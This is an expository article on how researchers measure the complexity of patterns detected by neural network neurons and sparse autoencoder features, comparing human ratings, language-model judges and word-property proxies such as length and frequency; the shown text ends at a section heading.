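# Measuring the Complexity of Patterns Detected by Neural Network Units

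## What a unit detects and what "complex" can mean

A neural network passes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, through a stack of layers to produce an output. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below and computes a new list. A language model does this for every token in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Each position in a layer's list is a neuron, and its value at a given token is its activation. Researchers say that a neuron detects a pattern when its activation stays near zero on most text but rises sharply where the pattern occurs. The pattern may be as small as a single punctuation mark or as broad as a theme that runs through a whole text. Several research groups have tried to measure how complex such patterns are, but they have not all measured the same thing.

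### Neurons, features and activations

The usual way to find out what a neuron detects is to run the network over a large sample of text, record the neuron's activation at every token, and read the passages where it is highest. These passages, called the neuron's top-activating examples, are often unrelated to one another. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated patterns is called polysemantic.

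One suspected cause is superposition, the idea that a network represents more patterns than it has neurons by giving each pattern its own combination of neurons. But Bricken and colleagues also give a small example in which a mixed neuron achieves a lower loss than a single-pattern neuron without any superposition. Suppose that exactly one of four equally common patterns A, B, C and D is present at a time, that each is followed by a different token, and that the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron is on for A alone, the model predicts perfectly after A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the mixed neuron.

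The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull such mixtures apart. It is a second, small network that rewrites a layer's list of activations x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, each f is a number that measures how strongly that direction is present at the current token, and b is a constant. Training penalises the SAE for errors in reproducing x and for the total size of the f values, so most of them are zero on any one token. A direction together with its f is a feature, and f is the feature's activation. In the run that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely, the SAE extracted 4,096 features from 512 neurons. Neurons and features both give one number per token, and "unit" can mean either.

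Features tend to fit a single explanation better than neurons do. Bricken and colleagues had an annotator score neurons and features on this without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not even guess at an explanation. The median feature scored 12, and the group considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports the same contrast in a far larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, where neurons in a random sample typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

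Top-activating examples can still mislead, for features as well as neurons. One of the 4,096 features detects Arabic script. Arabic makes up 98% of the tokens where its activation is high, but only 25% where it is barely active. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when only their strongest activations are examined, so they sampled evenly across the whole range. Any complexity score based only on the top examples has this problem.

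A unit is also distinct from the thing it detects. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reserve "feature" for the number inside the network and "concept" for a quality that a text may or may not have. They call a feature interpretable when its values track whether one concept is present. Complexity here is a property of the concept, or more loosely of the pattern. Researchers can study that pattern only through the unit's activations, and a polysemantic unit has no single pattern to study.

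### Why anyone wants a number

The simplest reason to score each unit's complexity is that there are too many units to read. An SAE on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, can have 24,576 features. With scores, a researcher can average over each layer and compare layers. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,000 features per layer to examine the claim that later layers detect more complex patterns, which also appears in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024).

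The same averaging would work across time. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared snapshots of Pythia 1B, an open language model, taken after training on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. They used a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one set of features for all the snapshots at once, so that each feature can be tracked from one to the next. Features that mattered at the two early snapshots included one for the word fragment "-ans" (as in "vans") and one for "-ists". A feature specific to the middle snapshot detected plural nouns for people, and one specific to the last detected nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". Bayazit and colleagues interpreted this as a shift from particular tokens towards more abstract categories. But their evidence for the shift consists of descriptions of the ten most influential features per snapshot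 for a given task, out of 16,384 features in the crosscoder. A score that a program could compute for every feature would make the claim much easier to check.

A third use for a complexity measure is in comparing features across models. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) asked whether two language models of different design, Pythia-160M and Mamba, contain the same features. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most closely over a million tokens. These best matches had an average correlation of 0.74. When they inspected the pairs by hand, they found that those with a correlation near 1 were mostly features for individual tokens. Pairs that shared a broader theme mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.8, apparently because two features can share a theme but differ over which passages activate them most. The correlation therefore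 reflects simplicity as well as similarity, and separating the two requires some measure of complexity.

Measuring complexity can also help researchers decide which features to study. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their trained model, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. The SAE still produced many features for single tokens, such as "span" and "file". A single-token feature is therefore weak evidence of anything interesting in the model, since the text alone can produce one. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) separates a sample of 1,000 features into those that a surface rule explains (an exact token, a fixed phrase, a punctuation mark) and those that need a concept.

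### Five meanings of "complex"

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) acknowledges that complexity is difficult to measure because a feature's activation may have several causes that nobody yet fully understands. Complexity is also difficult to measure because the word covers at least five properties, and people switch between them without noticing.

Abstraction is how far the pattern is from any exact string of characters. Boggust and colleagues describe features in a small formal language with three levels of abstraction. The lowest matches an exact string, such as "color". The next matches the forms of a word, such as "color", "colors" and "coloring". The highest matches a category, so that "red" and "blue" both count. Themes might be a further level above categories; Wang and colleagues give the example "feelings of togetherness". An abstract pattern need not have the other properties. A unit that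 detects items of clothing would be at the category level, but the word "trousers" alone would match its pattern.

The number of conditions is how many things must be true at once for the unit to become active. For example, a unit that is active only on "white" in the phrase "black and white" would have three conditions, one for each word and its position. All three concern exact words, so the pattern is not at all abstract.

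The amount of context a unit needs depends on how far back in the text the evidence lies, and a pattern with fewer conditions can need more context. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for DNA sequences that responds to long runs of the capital letters A, C, G and T. This is a single, simple condition, but a short run is weak evidence of DNA, since "CAT" might be part of a gene or an animal in a headline. The feature sometimes stays inactive for the first few tokens of a sequence and becomes active only as the run continues. It can therefore need more text than a unit that detects "black and white", a pattern with three conditions.

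Variety is the range of different inputs that satisfy the pattern. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), a study of a model trained on hospital records, uses "complexity" in roughly this sense when it counts the distinct types of token that activate a feature. A pattern can have high variety without being difficult to recognise. Arabic, Farsi and Urdu text can all activate the Arabic feature, which covers a very large number of different words, but a few lines of code can recognise the script from the numerical codes of its characters. Variety is harder to interpret for polysemantic units. The neuron for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean accepts an enormous range of inputs, but these are four alternative ways to activate it, with no idea connecting them. Whether to treat that range as complexity is a choice, and anyone who measures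 complexity only by counting token types has implicitly chosen to do so.

Processing is the work a network must do to extract the pattern from the raw input. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, studied 10,000 features from the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs. A simple calculation on the early layers recovers some of them, such as features for colour, while others become readable only at the very end. The researchers explain the idea with encryption. Suppose the pattern is "this picture shows grass" and every picture is encrypted. Encryption is reversible, so no information is lost. The pattern is exactly as abstract as before and covers the same number of pictures, but a network given only the encrypted versions would have to break the cipher to detect the grass. Shuffling the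 pixels has a similar but milder effect.

Several of these properties may well rise together in most real units, but testing this requires more than a single score that blends all five.

### What would make a measure valid

Like the personality traits for which psychologists first developed formal tests of validity, complexity cannot be measured directly, the way height can with a ruler. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the social scientists' term "construct" for a theoretical quantity that can be measured only through imperfect indicators. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) says that an indicator's results should correlate "with, and only with," tests for similar phenomena.

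A measure of pattern complexity should agree with other measures of the same property, which psychologists call convergent validity. It should also not merely track something else, such as how frequent the activating words are, which they call discriminant validity. For instance, a score based on word rarity would rank a unit that detects one obscure chemical name above a unit that detects sarcasm in everyday speech, because it would measure rarity rather than complexity.

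Failures of the second kind are easy to overlook. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, which are standard tests that developers use to compare models, and checked which benchmarks ranked the models alike. The accuracy score of BBQ, a popular test of social bias, ranked the models more as tests of reasoning did than as other tests of bias did, which readers could not have inferred from the test's name.

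Desai and colleagues add two cautions that also apply here. The first is that agreement can come from a shared method. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format or scoring correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept. Two complexity scores might likewise agree only because the same language model produced both from the same ten examples. Agreement between a language model's rating and a different kind of measure, such as an experiment that removes words from the context, would be much stronger evidence. The second caution is that when two tests of reasoning disagree, one of them may be faulty, or they may rest on different and equally defensible ideas of what reasoning is. Because "complex" has five possible meanings, the second explanation will often be the right one. A count of activating tokens and a measure of necessary context can disagree about a unit while each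 is correct about its own property, so a researcher has to say which property a score is meant to measure before its agreement with anything else means much.

### Five example detectors

The differences between measures are easiest to see on units simple enough to work through by hand. The five detectors below are invented, and each word or symbol they are active on counts as one token.

| Invented detector | Active on | Example where it is active | Example where it is silent |
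|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement detector | the token "Advertisement", in any text | "Advertisement" above a news story | "a commercial break" |
| Expect-to detector | "to" directly after a form of the verb "expect" | "she expected to win", at "to" | "she wanted to win" |
| Colour detector | the words "red", "blue", "green" and "yellow", in any text | "a blue door", at "blue" | "a wooden door" |
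| Political-left detector | "left", in political text only | "the left opposed the tax cut", at "left" | "turn left at the bank" |
| Mixed detector | "by", "(" and "then", in any text | "written by hand", at "by" | "written with care" |

The mixed detector is polysemantic by design: its three tokens share no meaning and no grammatical role.

Real units come close to some of these. Boggust and colleagues found two features in different layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, that both activate on "Advertisement", and a GPT-2 feature that activates on variants of "expected to". They also found a tangled feature whose description listed "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and an arrow, among other things, under the vague heading of syntax.

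## Ratings by people and by language models

The most direct way to measure a pattern's complexity is to ask a person to rate it. The person reads the passages where a unit is most active, decides what they have in common, and says how simple or complex the pattern looks. Researchers usually treat these ratings as the standard for measures that take less work, so it matters how people make them and whether a second person would agree.

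### Shallow and semantic patterns

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, collected judgements of this kind for the neurons of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. About two thirds of a transformer's parameters sit in its feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately. A feed-forward layer compares the position's list of numbers x with a set of stored lists, the keys k. It then adds up a second set of stored lists, the values v, each in proportion to how well its key matched:

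mᵢ = max(0, x · kᵢ)

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Each key therefore defines one neuron, and mᵢ is that neuron's activation. The model had 16 layers with 4,096 keys each, 65,536 in total, and was trained on over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Geva and colleagues studied 160 keys, 10 drawn at random from each layer.

They cut the training text into sentences and computed each key's activation on every prefix of every sentence. For example, the prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each key, one graduate student in natural language processing then read the 25 prefixes with the highest activation. The student looked for patterns that recurred in at least three prefixes, a minimum meant to rule out coincidence. The student described each pattern, marked which prefixes contained it, and labelled it as shallow, such as a repeated word or phrase, or semantic,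 such as a repeated topic.

The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes contained at least one of these patterns. For example, a key in the first layer responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes", a shallow pattern, while a key in layer 16 responded to sentences about television shows with no obvious wording in common, a semantic pattern. Shallow patterns accounted for most of the labelled prefixes in layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns became more prominent in layers 10 to 16. This is early evidence from human labelling that later layers detect more complex patterns.

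The label "semantic" covered different kinds of patterns. One was the television topic. Another, from a key in layer 13, was closer to a type of phrase than to a topic, since it consisted of prefixes that stop partway through a time range, such as "from 7:00 pm Friday until".

Geva and colleagues print all 25 prefixes for one key in layer 5, so readers can check the labels. Twenty-one of the prefixes end in the word "press", a pattern that the student labelled shallow. The student also found a semantic pattern, news and the press, in four prefixes, three of which also end in "press". Three prefixes fit neither pattern. The student counted "The company receives bad press" as news-related but not "At the post-match press", although the next word is presumably "conference". A second reader might easily have counted differently. Only one student read each key, so the study has no measure of agreement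 between readers.

Keys averaged 3.6 patterns each, so a typical key also had no single pattern to rate. Geva and colleagues instead labelled patterns and then counted prefixes. Their comparison of layers therefore describes what the examples have in common and does not score the complexity of individual neurons.

They also ran an automatic check on a sample of 1,600 keys, 100 per layer, using the 50 strongest examples for each key. They removed the first token, the last token or a random one from each example and measured how much the activation changed. Removing the last token changed the activation more than removing the first, but it had less effect in the upper layers than in the lower ones. A neuron that detects a particular final word should depend heavily on that word, so the result fits the students' labels.

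However, the test measures dependence on the final token, not abstraction. Of the five example detectors, the colour detector and the advertisement detector would both stop firing if the last word were removed, even though only the colour detector responds to a category. A drop in dependence on the last token is good evidence that a neuron uses more context, but it cannot distinguish a neuron for one word from a neuron for a whole class of words.

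### A five-point scale

Many patterns fall between a single word and a topic, so two labels measure complexity only coarsely. In June 2024 the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a complexity scale with five levels.

| Score | What the feature detects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One token | an opening bracket |
| 2 | One word or token, in several spellings or languages | the word "dog" |
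| 3 | A phrase, a category or a type of sentence structure | website addresses |
| 4 | A larger structure with a meaning of its own | return statements in computer code |
| 5 | An interesting theme that unites very different contexts | feelings of togetherness |

The team needed the scale to compare types of sparse autoencoder (SAE). Newer types could reproduce a layer's activations more accurately with the same number of active features, but this would not be worthwhile if the features became harder to understand. The team therefore scored 100 features by hand without knowing which SAE each one came from. They rated consistency on a separate five-point scale, from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions). The raters read top-activating examples and examples from several other ranges of activation. They did not see the weakest activations, which look different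 in different types of SAE and would have revealed the type.

The scores showed no discernible difference between the SAEs. This result was favorable for the newer types, but it is little help in judging whether the complexity scale works, since raters who picked numbers at random would also have found no difference. Anthropic does not report how many people did the scoring or how well they agreed. It asks readers to treat the update as they would a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting.

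A larger problem is that the scale mixes several meanings of "complex". A score of 3 can go to a feature for the exact phrase "black and white", which has three conditions and no abstraction, or to a feature for items of clothing, which is abstract but has only one condition. A 5, the top score, requires both abstraction and variety. If a feature detected arguments that a contract is void, and these appeared only in court judgments, the pattern would be highly abstract but its contexts would be too similar for a 5. The Arabic-script feature covers an enormous range of words with very little abstraction, and would probably get a 3. Level 5 also requires the theme to be interesting, which depends on the rater as much as on the feature.

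The scores are also only ranks. Averaging them for each layer assumes that the step from one spelling of "dog" to several is the same size as the step from return statements to togetherness, and nothing in the rubric supports that assumption. Reporting the share of features at each level would avoid it.

### Language models as raters

A person can rate 100 features in a reasonable time, but the SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained on the 12 layers of Pythia-160M have almost 300,000. The group therefore used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to score features on Anthropic's scale. Each prompt contained the scale's five levels and a feature's ten strongest examples, each 17 tokens long, with the activation value for every token. GPT-4o had to infer what the strongly activated tokens had in common and reply with a single number.

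The group wanted the scores so they could test whether the weaker matches between Pythia and Mamba features were due to complexity. For comparison, they also matched every Pythia feature to its closest counterpart in two other sets of features. One set came from a second Pythia model, trained from a different random starting point and with the data in a different order. The other came from a new SAE they trained on the original Pythia model.

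| Source of the matching features | Mean correlation of best matches |
|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |
| Pythia, trained again | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, with a new SAE | 0.81 |

In the comparisons with Mamba and with the retrained Pythia, features with lower complexity scores tended to have closer matches. The relationship was weaker when only the SAE changed. Wang and colleagues concluded that complexity explains part of the apparent difference between architectures. If a theme feature matches equally poorly in Mamba and in the retrained Pythia, Mamba's design is not the cause. They therefore subtracted one correlation from the other for each Pythia feature, and the difference was close to zero for more than 60% of them.

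The result is also modest evidence that GPT-4o's scores are valid. GPT-4o read ten short excerpts from a single model, whereas the correlations came from a million tokens and two sets of features, so a shared method is unlikely to explain the agreement. However, a correlation across the whole scale does not show that the scores separate a 3 from a 4. Features for individual tokens have correlations near 1, so a rater who recognised only those features and guessed at the rest would still produce a relationship in the same direction.

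So few features received a 5 that the group left that level out of its plots. Rich themes may be rare in models this small. The 17-token excerpts, each about one line of print, may also be too short to reveal them, since a theme such as togetherness can take a paragraph to become apparent. If so, GPT-4o's scores would be too low for the features that should score highest.

*Beyond Token Scale* uses fewer levels and spells out what each one requires. The study compares five kinds of SAE on one layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a larger and more recent language model. Two kinds process one token at a time, as SAEs usually do. The other three process the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens, in the hope that features will then follow what a passage is about and depend less on particular words. From each SAE, 1,000 features chosen at random went to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model that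 served as the judge. For each feature it received ten strongly activating contexts from ten different documents, without the activation values or the name of the SAE, and it had to choose one of three levels:

- Level 0 means that no reusable rule covers at least six of the ten contexts.
- Level 1 means that a single surface rule explains at least eight of them. An exact token, a fixed phrase, a name, a punctuation mark and a piece of local syntax all count as surface rules.
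- Level 2 means that one semantic or functional concept is the best explanation for at least six.

A feature counts as high-level if it reaches level 2 and no single surface rule could explain it. In the SAE that reconstructs a chunk's average activation, 34.8% of features were high-level, compared with 17.2% in BatchTopK, a standard token-by-token SAE, and 16.8% in the other token-by-token SAE. With 1,000 features per SAE, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so chance cannot explain a gap this large. If the judge's levels are right, the amount of text an SAE processes at once appears to affect the kind of features it learns.

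The remaining 83% of BatchTopK features include both features with a simple pattern and features with no recognisable pattern. A low percentage can therefore mean that an SAE's features are simple or that they are incoherent. These are very different findings for a study of complexity, and distinguishing them would require separate percentages for levels 0 and 1.

*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) does separate incoherent features from the rest, by having GPT-4o sort features into low-level, high-level and undiscernible. But its definition of a high-level feature is almost the reverse of the one in the chunk study. Its low-level features help to settle the meaning of individual words, and include one for units of weight. Its high-level features capture the structure of a sentence or a longer stretch of text, and include one for the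 construction "more [X] than [Y]". Under the rules of *Beyond Token Scale*, "more [X] than [Y]" would probably count as local syntax and fail, whereas units of weight could pass as a concept. The two schemes would thus rank these two features in opposite orders, so a percentage of "high-level" features can't be interpreted without the rules used to assign the label.

### How far raters agree

The basic test of a rating scale is to have two people score the same features independently and compare the results. Neither Geva and colleagues nor Anthropic published a measure of such agreement for complexity, and the only judge *Beyond Token Scale* describes for its census is a language model. For *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers wrote a description of each feature and rated its interpretability and semantic complexity from 0 to 100. The paper cautions that the choice of annotators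 certainly influenced the results, and that ratings from a truly random sample of people would probably have varied more.

The best available guide is how well people agree on related questions. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators independently judged 40 features. Their ratings of how plausible each feature's explanation was differed by at most one point for 92.5% of the features, but they assigned the same relation label to only 70%.

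Percentages like these can flatter the raters, because two people who answer at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement, corrects for this. If p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The relation labels had a kappa of 0.58. For the plausibility ratings, a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones came to 0.84. Rating complexity resembles both tasks. The levels form an order, as plausibility ratings do, but a rater must first decide what kind of pattern the examples share. Agreement on complexity could therefore fall anywhere in this range, or below it.

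How well a language model agrees with people varies a great deal with the task. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), three psychologists and a large Qwen model independently judged whether each of 723 candidate features was valid. The psychologists, after discussing their disagreements, accepted 138. The model accepted 286, including 103 of the psychologists' 138. These counts mean that both rejected 402 features, so they agreed on 505 of the 723, or 70%. That is the same percentage as for the relation labels, but here the
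psychologists and the model each rejected most features, so chance alone would produce about 56% agreement, and kappa is only 0.31. The model was also much more lenient, as the psychologists had rejected nearly two thirds of the features it accepted. A model that was equally lenient about complexity would find themes where people see none.

Agreement was much higher in *C2R* (2026). Three people predicted where a feature would be active from an explanation of it, a task researchers normally give to a language model, and GPT-5-mini's answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time. However, this task has correct answers, which researchers can look up in the recorded activations. No such record exists for complexity, so success at prediction is weak evidence that a model can rate complexity well.

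Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 100 features and found nearly the same share of features in each of their three categories. The shares could match even if the model and the annotators disagreed about individual features. For example, if people called 50 features low-level and 50 high-level, a model that gave the opposite answer for every feature would also report 50 and 50. Matching shares are enough to estimate the average complexity of a layer, provided that they match in every layer, but not to decide whether to trust the score of a particular feature.

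The preprint by Wang and colleagues does not compare GPT-4o's complexity scores with human ones. The group later compared GPT-4o's scoring with that of human experts and considered it effective. This is the right kind of check for an automated rater, but its usefulness depends on whether the experts would have agreed with one another.

### Features with no common theme

Raters must find a pattern before they can rate its complexity, and often there isn't one. *Beyond Token Scale* and Shi and colleagues both have a category for features without a pattern, but Anthropic's complexity scale does not. *Llama Scope* (2024) used GPT-4o to apply Anthropic's consistency scale to 768 features from SAEs trained on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. About 10% were not interpretable, and a manual reading of some of the features gave a similar figure. The share is likely to be much higher for neurons, since annotators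 in Bricken and colleagues' test could not guess at an explanation for the median neuron.

A complexity score is meaningless for a unit that detects no coherent pattern, but the prompt that Wang and colleagues used for complexity always requires a number. They had GPT-4o score consistency in a separate prompt. In their results, features whose best match had a correlation below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable, whereas the complex but coherent ones mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.8. Treating a low correlation as a sign of complexity would therefore rank the incoherent features as the most complex.

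It would be safer to ask first whether each feature is consistent, and to rate complexity only for those that are. The first step could follow *Jumping Ahead* (2024), in which five human raters saw examples from the full range of a feature's activation and said whether the feature had mostly one meaning. They could also answer "maybe."

### The example detectors on three scales

Scoring the five example detectors by hand reveals cases that the written rules don't cover. The scores below are based on the assumption that each detector's tokens appear about equally often among its strongest examples.

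| Invented detector | Labels from Geva and colleagues | Anthropic scale | Levels from *Beyond Token Scale* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement detector | shallow | 1 | 1 |
| Expect-to detector | shallow | 3, as a phrase | 1 |
| Colour detector | one semantic pattern or four shallow ones | 3, as a category | 2, unless a list of four words counts as one surface rule |
| Political-left detector | one shallow pattern and one semantic | 1 or 4 | 1 |
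| Mixed detector | three shallow patterns | no suitable level | 0 |

Only the advertisement detector is clearly a simple pattern on all three scales. The expect-to and colour detectors get the same score on Anthropic's scale, but the other two scales can separate them. The colour detector's score also depends on which examples are strongest. If nine of the top ten contained "red", a rater would reasonably conclude that the unit detects one word and give it a 1.

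The political-left detector is the hardest to rate. It is active on a single token, so it fits the wording of level 1 exactly. But Anthropic's example for level 4, return statements in code, has much the same structure, because "return" is an ordinary English word that counts only in a particular kind of text. A careful rater could defend either score, though they are three levels apart on a five-point scale.

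More detailed wording would only partly solve this, because the rater lacks the necessary evidence. The strongest examples all contain "left" in a political passage, and none contains a phrase like "turn left at the bank". Nobody can tell from those examples whether the unit needs the political context or whether the sample contained a lot of political text. The census in *Beyond Token Scale* has the same weakness. The rule "contains the word left" explains all ten contexts, so the detector would be judged a surface feature and fail, even though the rule wrongly predicts that the unit will respond to street directions. The study does show the judge four contexts where the feature is inactive, but for a different score, which tests how well an explanation fits a feature. Adding inactive contexts to a complexity rating would help too, but they would have to contain the same word, and four random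 passages would rarely include "left".

A rater who must give the mixed detector a single number has several bad options. A 1 is defensible because each of "by", "(" and "then" is a single token. A 3 is possible if the rater decides that they form a loose category of grammatical words, like the syntax heading in the description of the real tangled feature that Boggust and colleagues found. A rater might even notice how varied the contexts are, invent a theme to unite them, and give a 5. The procedure of Geva and colleagues handles this unit best because their readers list the patterns before labelling any of them, so they would record three shallow patterns. However, someone has to separate the patterns correctly for every unit, and the "press" key suggests that even a trained reader with 25 examples will find some of those decisions difficult.

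## Properties of the words that activate a unit

People and language models both have to work out what a unit detects before they can rate its complexity, which takes time or money for every unit. A word-property proxy skips this step and uses only the words that activate the unit. It treats long, rare or abstract words as a sign that the pattern is probably complex. This depends on two claims, that properties such as length reflect how complex a word is and that complex words imply a complex pattern. There is a lot of evidence for the first claim but very little for the second.

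### Averaging a word property

The calculation has five steps:

1. Run the network over a large sample of text and collect the tokens on which the unit is most active, for example the top 50.
2. Where a token is only part of a word, join it to its neighbours to recover the whole word.
3. Look up a property of each word. Candidates include its number of letters or syllables, its frequency in a corpus (a large collection of text), the age at which people typically learn it, and how concrete people judge it to be.
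4. Average the property over the words.
5. Compare the result with the average for the corpus.

If p₁ is the property of the first word, p₂ that of the second, and so on up to n words, the plain average is

P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

To make the strongest activations count most, a researcher can weight each word by the unit's activation a on it:

P = (a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₙpₙ) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

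For the comparison in the last step, let m be the corpus average and s the standard deviation, a measure of how far words typically lie from that average. Then

z = (P − m) / s

and a z of 2 for length means that the unit's words are, on average, two standard deviations longer than the words of the corpus.

Small choices in this procedure change the result. Suppose the colour detector's ten strongest examples contain "red" five times, "blue" three times, and "green" and "yellow" once each. Counting each distinct word once gives a mean length of 4.5 letters, while counting every occurrence gives 3.8. Weighting each occurrence by its activation gives 3.4 if the activation is 6 on "red" and 2 on the other words.

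The corpus average can also be calculated in two ways, by counting every occurrence of a word or by counting each word once. Running English text averages between four and five letters per word because short words like "the" and "of" recur so often. The average is much higher when each word is counted once. Dalvean (2024), in *Using Letter Positional Probabilities to Assess Word Complexity*, compiled such a list from children's picture books, and its words averaged 6.4 letters. The colour detector's average of 4.5 is therefore typical of running text, but simpler than the picture-book list.

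### What makes a word complex

The proxy is appealing because a laptop could use it to score every feature in a large SAE quickly. Two researchers with the same examples and word list would also get identical numbers, even if they disagreed about what the unit detects.

Word properties also predict how complex people find words. For *CompLex* (2020), people rated English words in their original sentences on a five-point scale from very easy to very difficult. A model that used hand-chosen properties such as length, frequency and syllable count predicted the ratings with an average error of 0.0853, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Predicting Lexical Complexity in English Texts* (Shardlow, Evans and Zampieri, 2021) enlarged this collection and reviewed two competitions in which teams tried to predict which words readers would find complex. Many teams relied on length and frequency, and a later analysis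 of the 2016 competition confirmed that length was related to the label "complex". The label was fairly noisy because a word in the training set, such as "motion", counted as complex if even one of 20 annotators marked it.

The largest effect of length comes from a study of French. Dalvean (2026), in *Using Letter Positional Probabilities to Assess French Word Complexity*, used data from an experiment that timed how quickly people could tell real words from invented ones. Of the 38,287 words that remained after cleaning, Dalvean treated the 5,000 with the slowest responses as complex and the 5,000 with the fastest as simple. The complex words averaged 9.77 letters and the simple ones 6.69. Classifying the words by length alone was correct for 77.27% of them, while guessing would achieve 50%. Adding seventeen other measures of word structure, including syllables and consonant clusters, raised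 accuracy only to 77.85%. Combining length with the letters in the first six positions instead raised it to 83.95%.

The 77.27% is a generous estimate of how well length separates simple words from complex ones, because the study left out the middle of the range, which held nearly three quarters of the words. Most words that a unit responds to would come from that middle. At the extremes, length identified 86% of the simple words but only 68% of the complex ones, so almost a third of the words that people were slowest to recognise were short enough to be classified as simple.

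Recognition speed is very different from the complexity of an idea, but a word's length also appears to carry some information about its meaning. *Conceptual complexity and the evolution of the lexicon* (Lewis and Frank, 2015) reported that longer words tend to refer to more complex meanings. According to the summary in *Verbal Perception and the Word Length Effect* (2016), Lewis and Frank's follow-up paper, *The length of words reflects their conceptual complexity* (2016), found a correlation between length and judged conceptual complexity in all 80 languages studied, and controlled for frequency, familiarity and concreteness. The same summary mentions an earlier study by Mikk and colleagues, which found a correlation of 0.86 between word length and judged semantic complexity.

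The first claim holds reasonably well. However, most of this research concerns how hard a word is for a reader, which is not one of the five meanings of "complex" that apply to patterns. According to Shardlow and colleagues, a reader may find a word complex because it is archaic, foreign, rare or highly specialised, or because it is a common word used in an uncommon sense. Length and frequency are plausible signs of the first four. They can't indicate an uncommon sense, which depends on the surrounding text, because a word's length and frequency stay the same whichever sense is used.

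The ratings in *CompLex* suggest the same gap. Context makes up most of the pattern for many units, but it appears to have little influence on how complex a word seems, because numerical summaries of the whole sentence predicted the ratings poorly. *CompLex* notes that better methods might find some influence.

### Length, frequency and concreteness

Even for words, it is hard to tell which property is responsible for a score. *Polysemy and brevity versus frequency in language* (2019) confirms, under several definitions of the variables, that frequent words tend to be shorter and have more meanings. Dalvean warns that what the French study calls complexity may be frequency, since the slowest words are probably also among the rarest and the fastest among the most common. The study did not include a measure of frequency that could have separated the two.

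Short, frequent words are more likely to have several meanings. "Left", for example, can be a direction, a political camp or the past tense of "leave", and a unit that responds to only one of these senses needs evidence from the context. A proxy for complexity based on word length or rarity therefore gives low scores to many of the words for which context matters most.

Concreteness and word length can give conflicting indications of complexity. In the vocabulary that *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) examined, log-frequency had a correlation of −0.49 with number of letters and −0.64 with concreteness. Frequent words thus tended to be shorter, which suggests simplicity, but also more abstract, which suggests complexity. A unit active on "of" and "if" would rank near the bottom by length and near the top by abstractness. Averaging the two rankings would arbitrarily put it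 somewhere in the middle.

A property that matters for people may not matter equally for a network. The same study compared the order in which children and four language models learn words. Frequency significantly predicted that order for all of them, but concreteness did so only for the children.

The sign of an effect can even depend on which other variables the analysis includes. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) compared the words of a dictionary with its "kernel", a core vocabulary that is enough to define all the rest. Kernel words were more concrete than the others in a simple comparison, but more abstract once the analysis accounted for age of acquisition and frequency. If the same happened with units, a researcher could report that later layers detect more or less abstract words, depending on which other properties the analysis included.

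Missing data can cause a large error without warning. Length can be measured for any word, but concreteness and age of acquisition come from surveys, which cover a limited number of words. *CLaC at SemEval-2016 Task 11* (2017), which describes an entry to the 2016 competition, used a database of 150,834 words, of which 8,228 had a concreteness score. The scores ran from 100 (very abstract) to 700 (very concrete), and the entry gave every missing word a 0, which made it more abstract than any scored word. If a researcher scored units this way, a detector for brand names or obscure minerals would appear to be one of the most abstract in the network. Newer collections are larger but still uneven. The one that *Where meaning lives* (2026) draws on covers from 703 to 79,671 words, depending on the property.

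### From the word to the pattern

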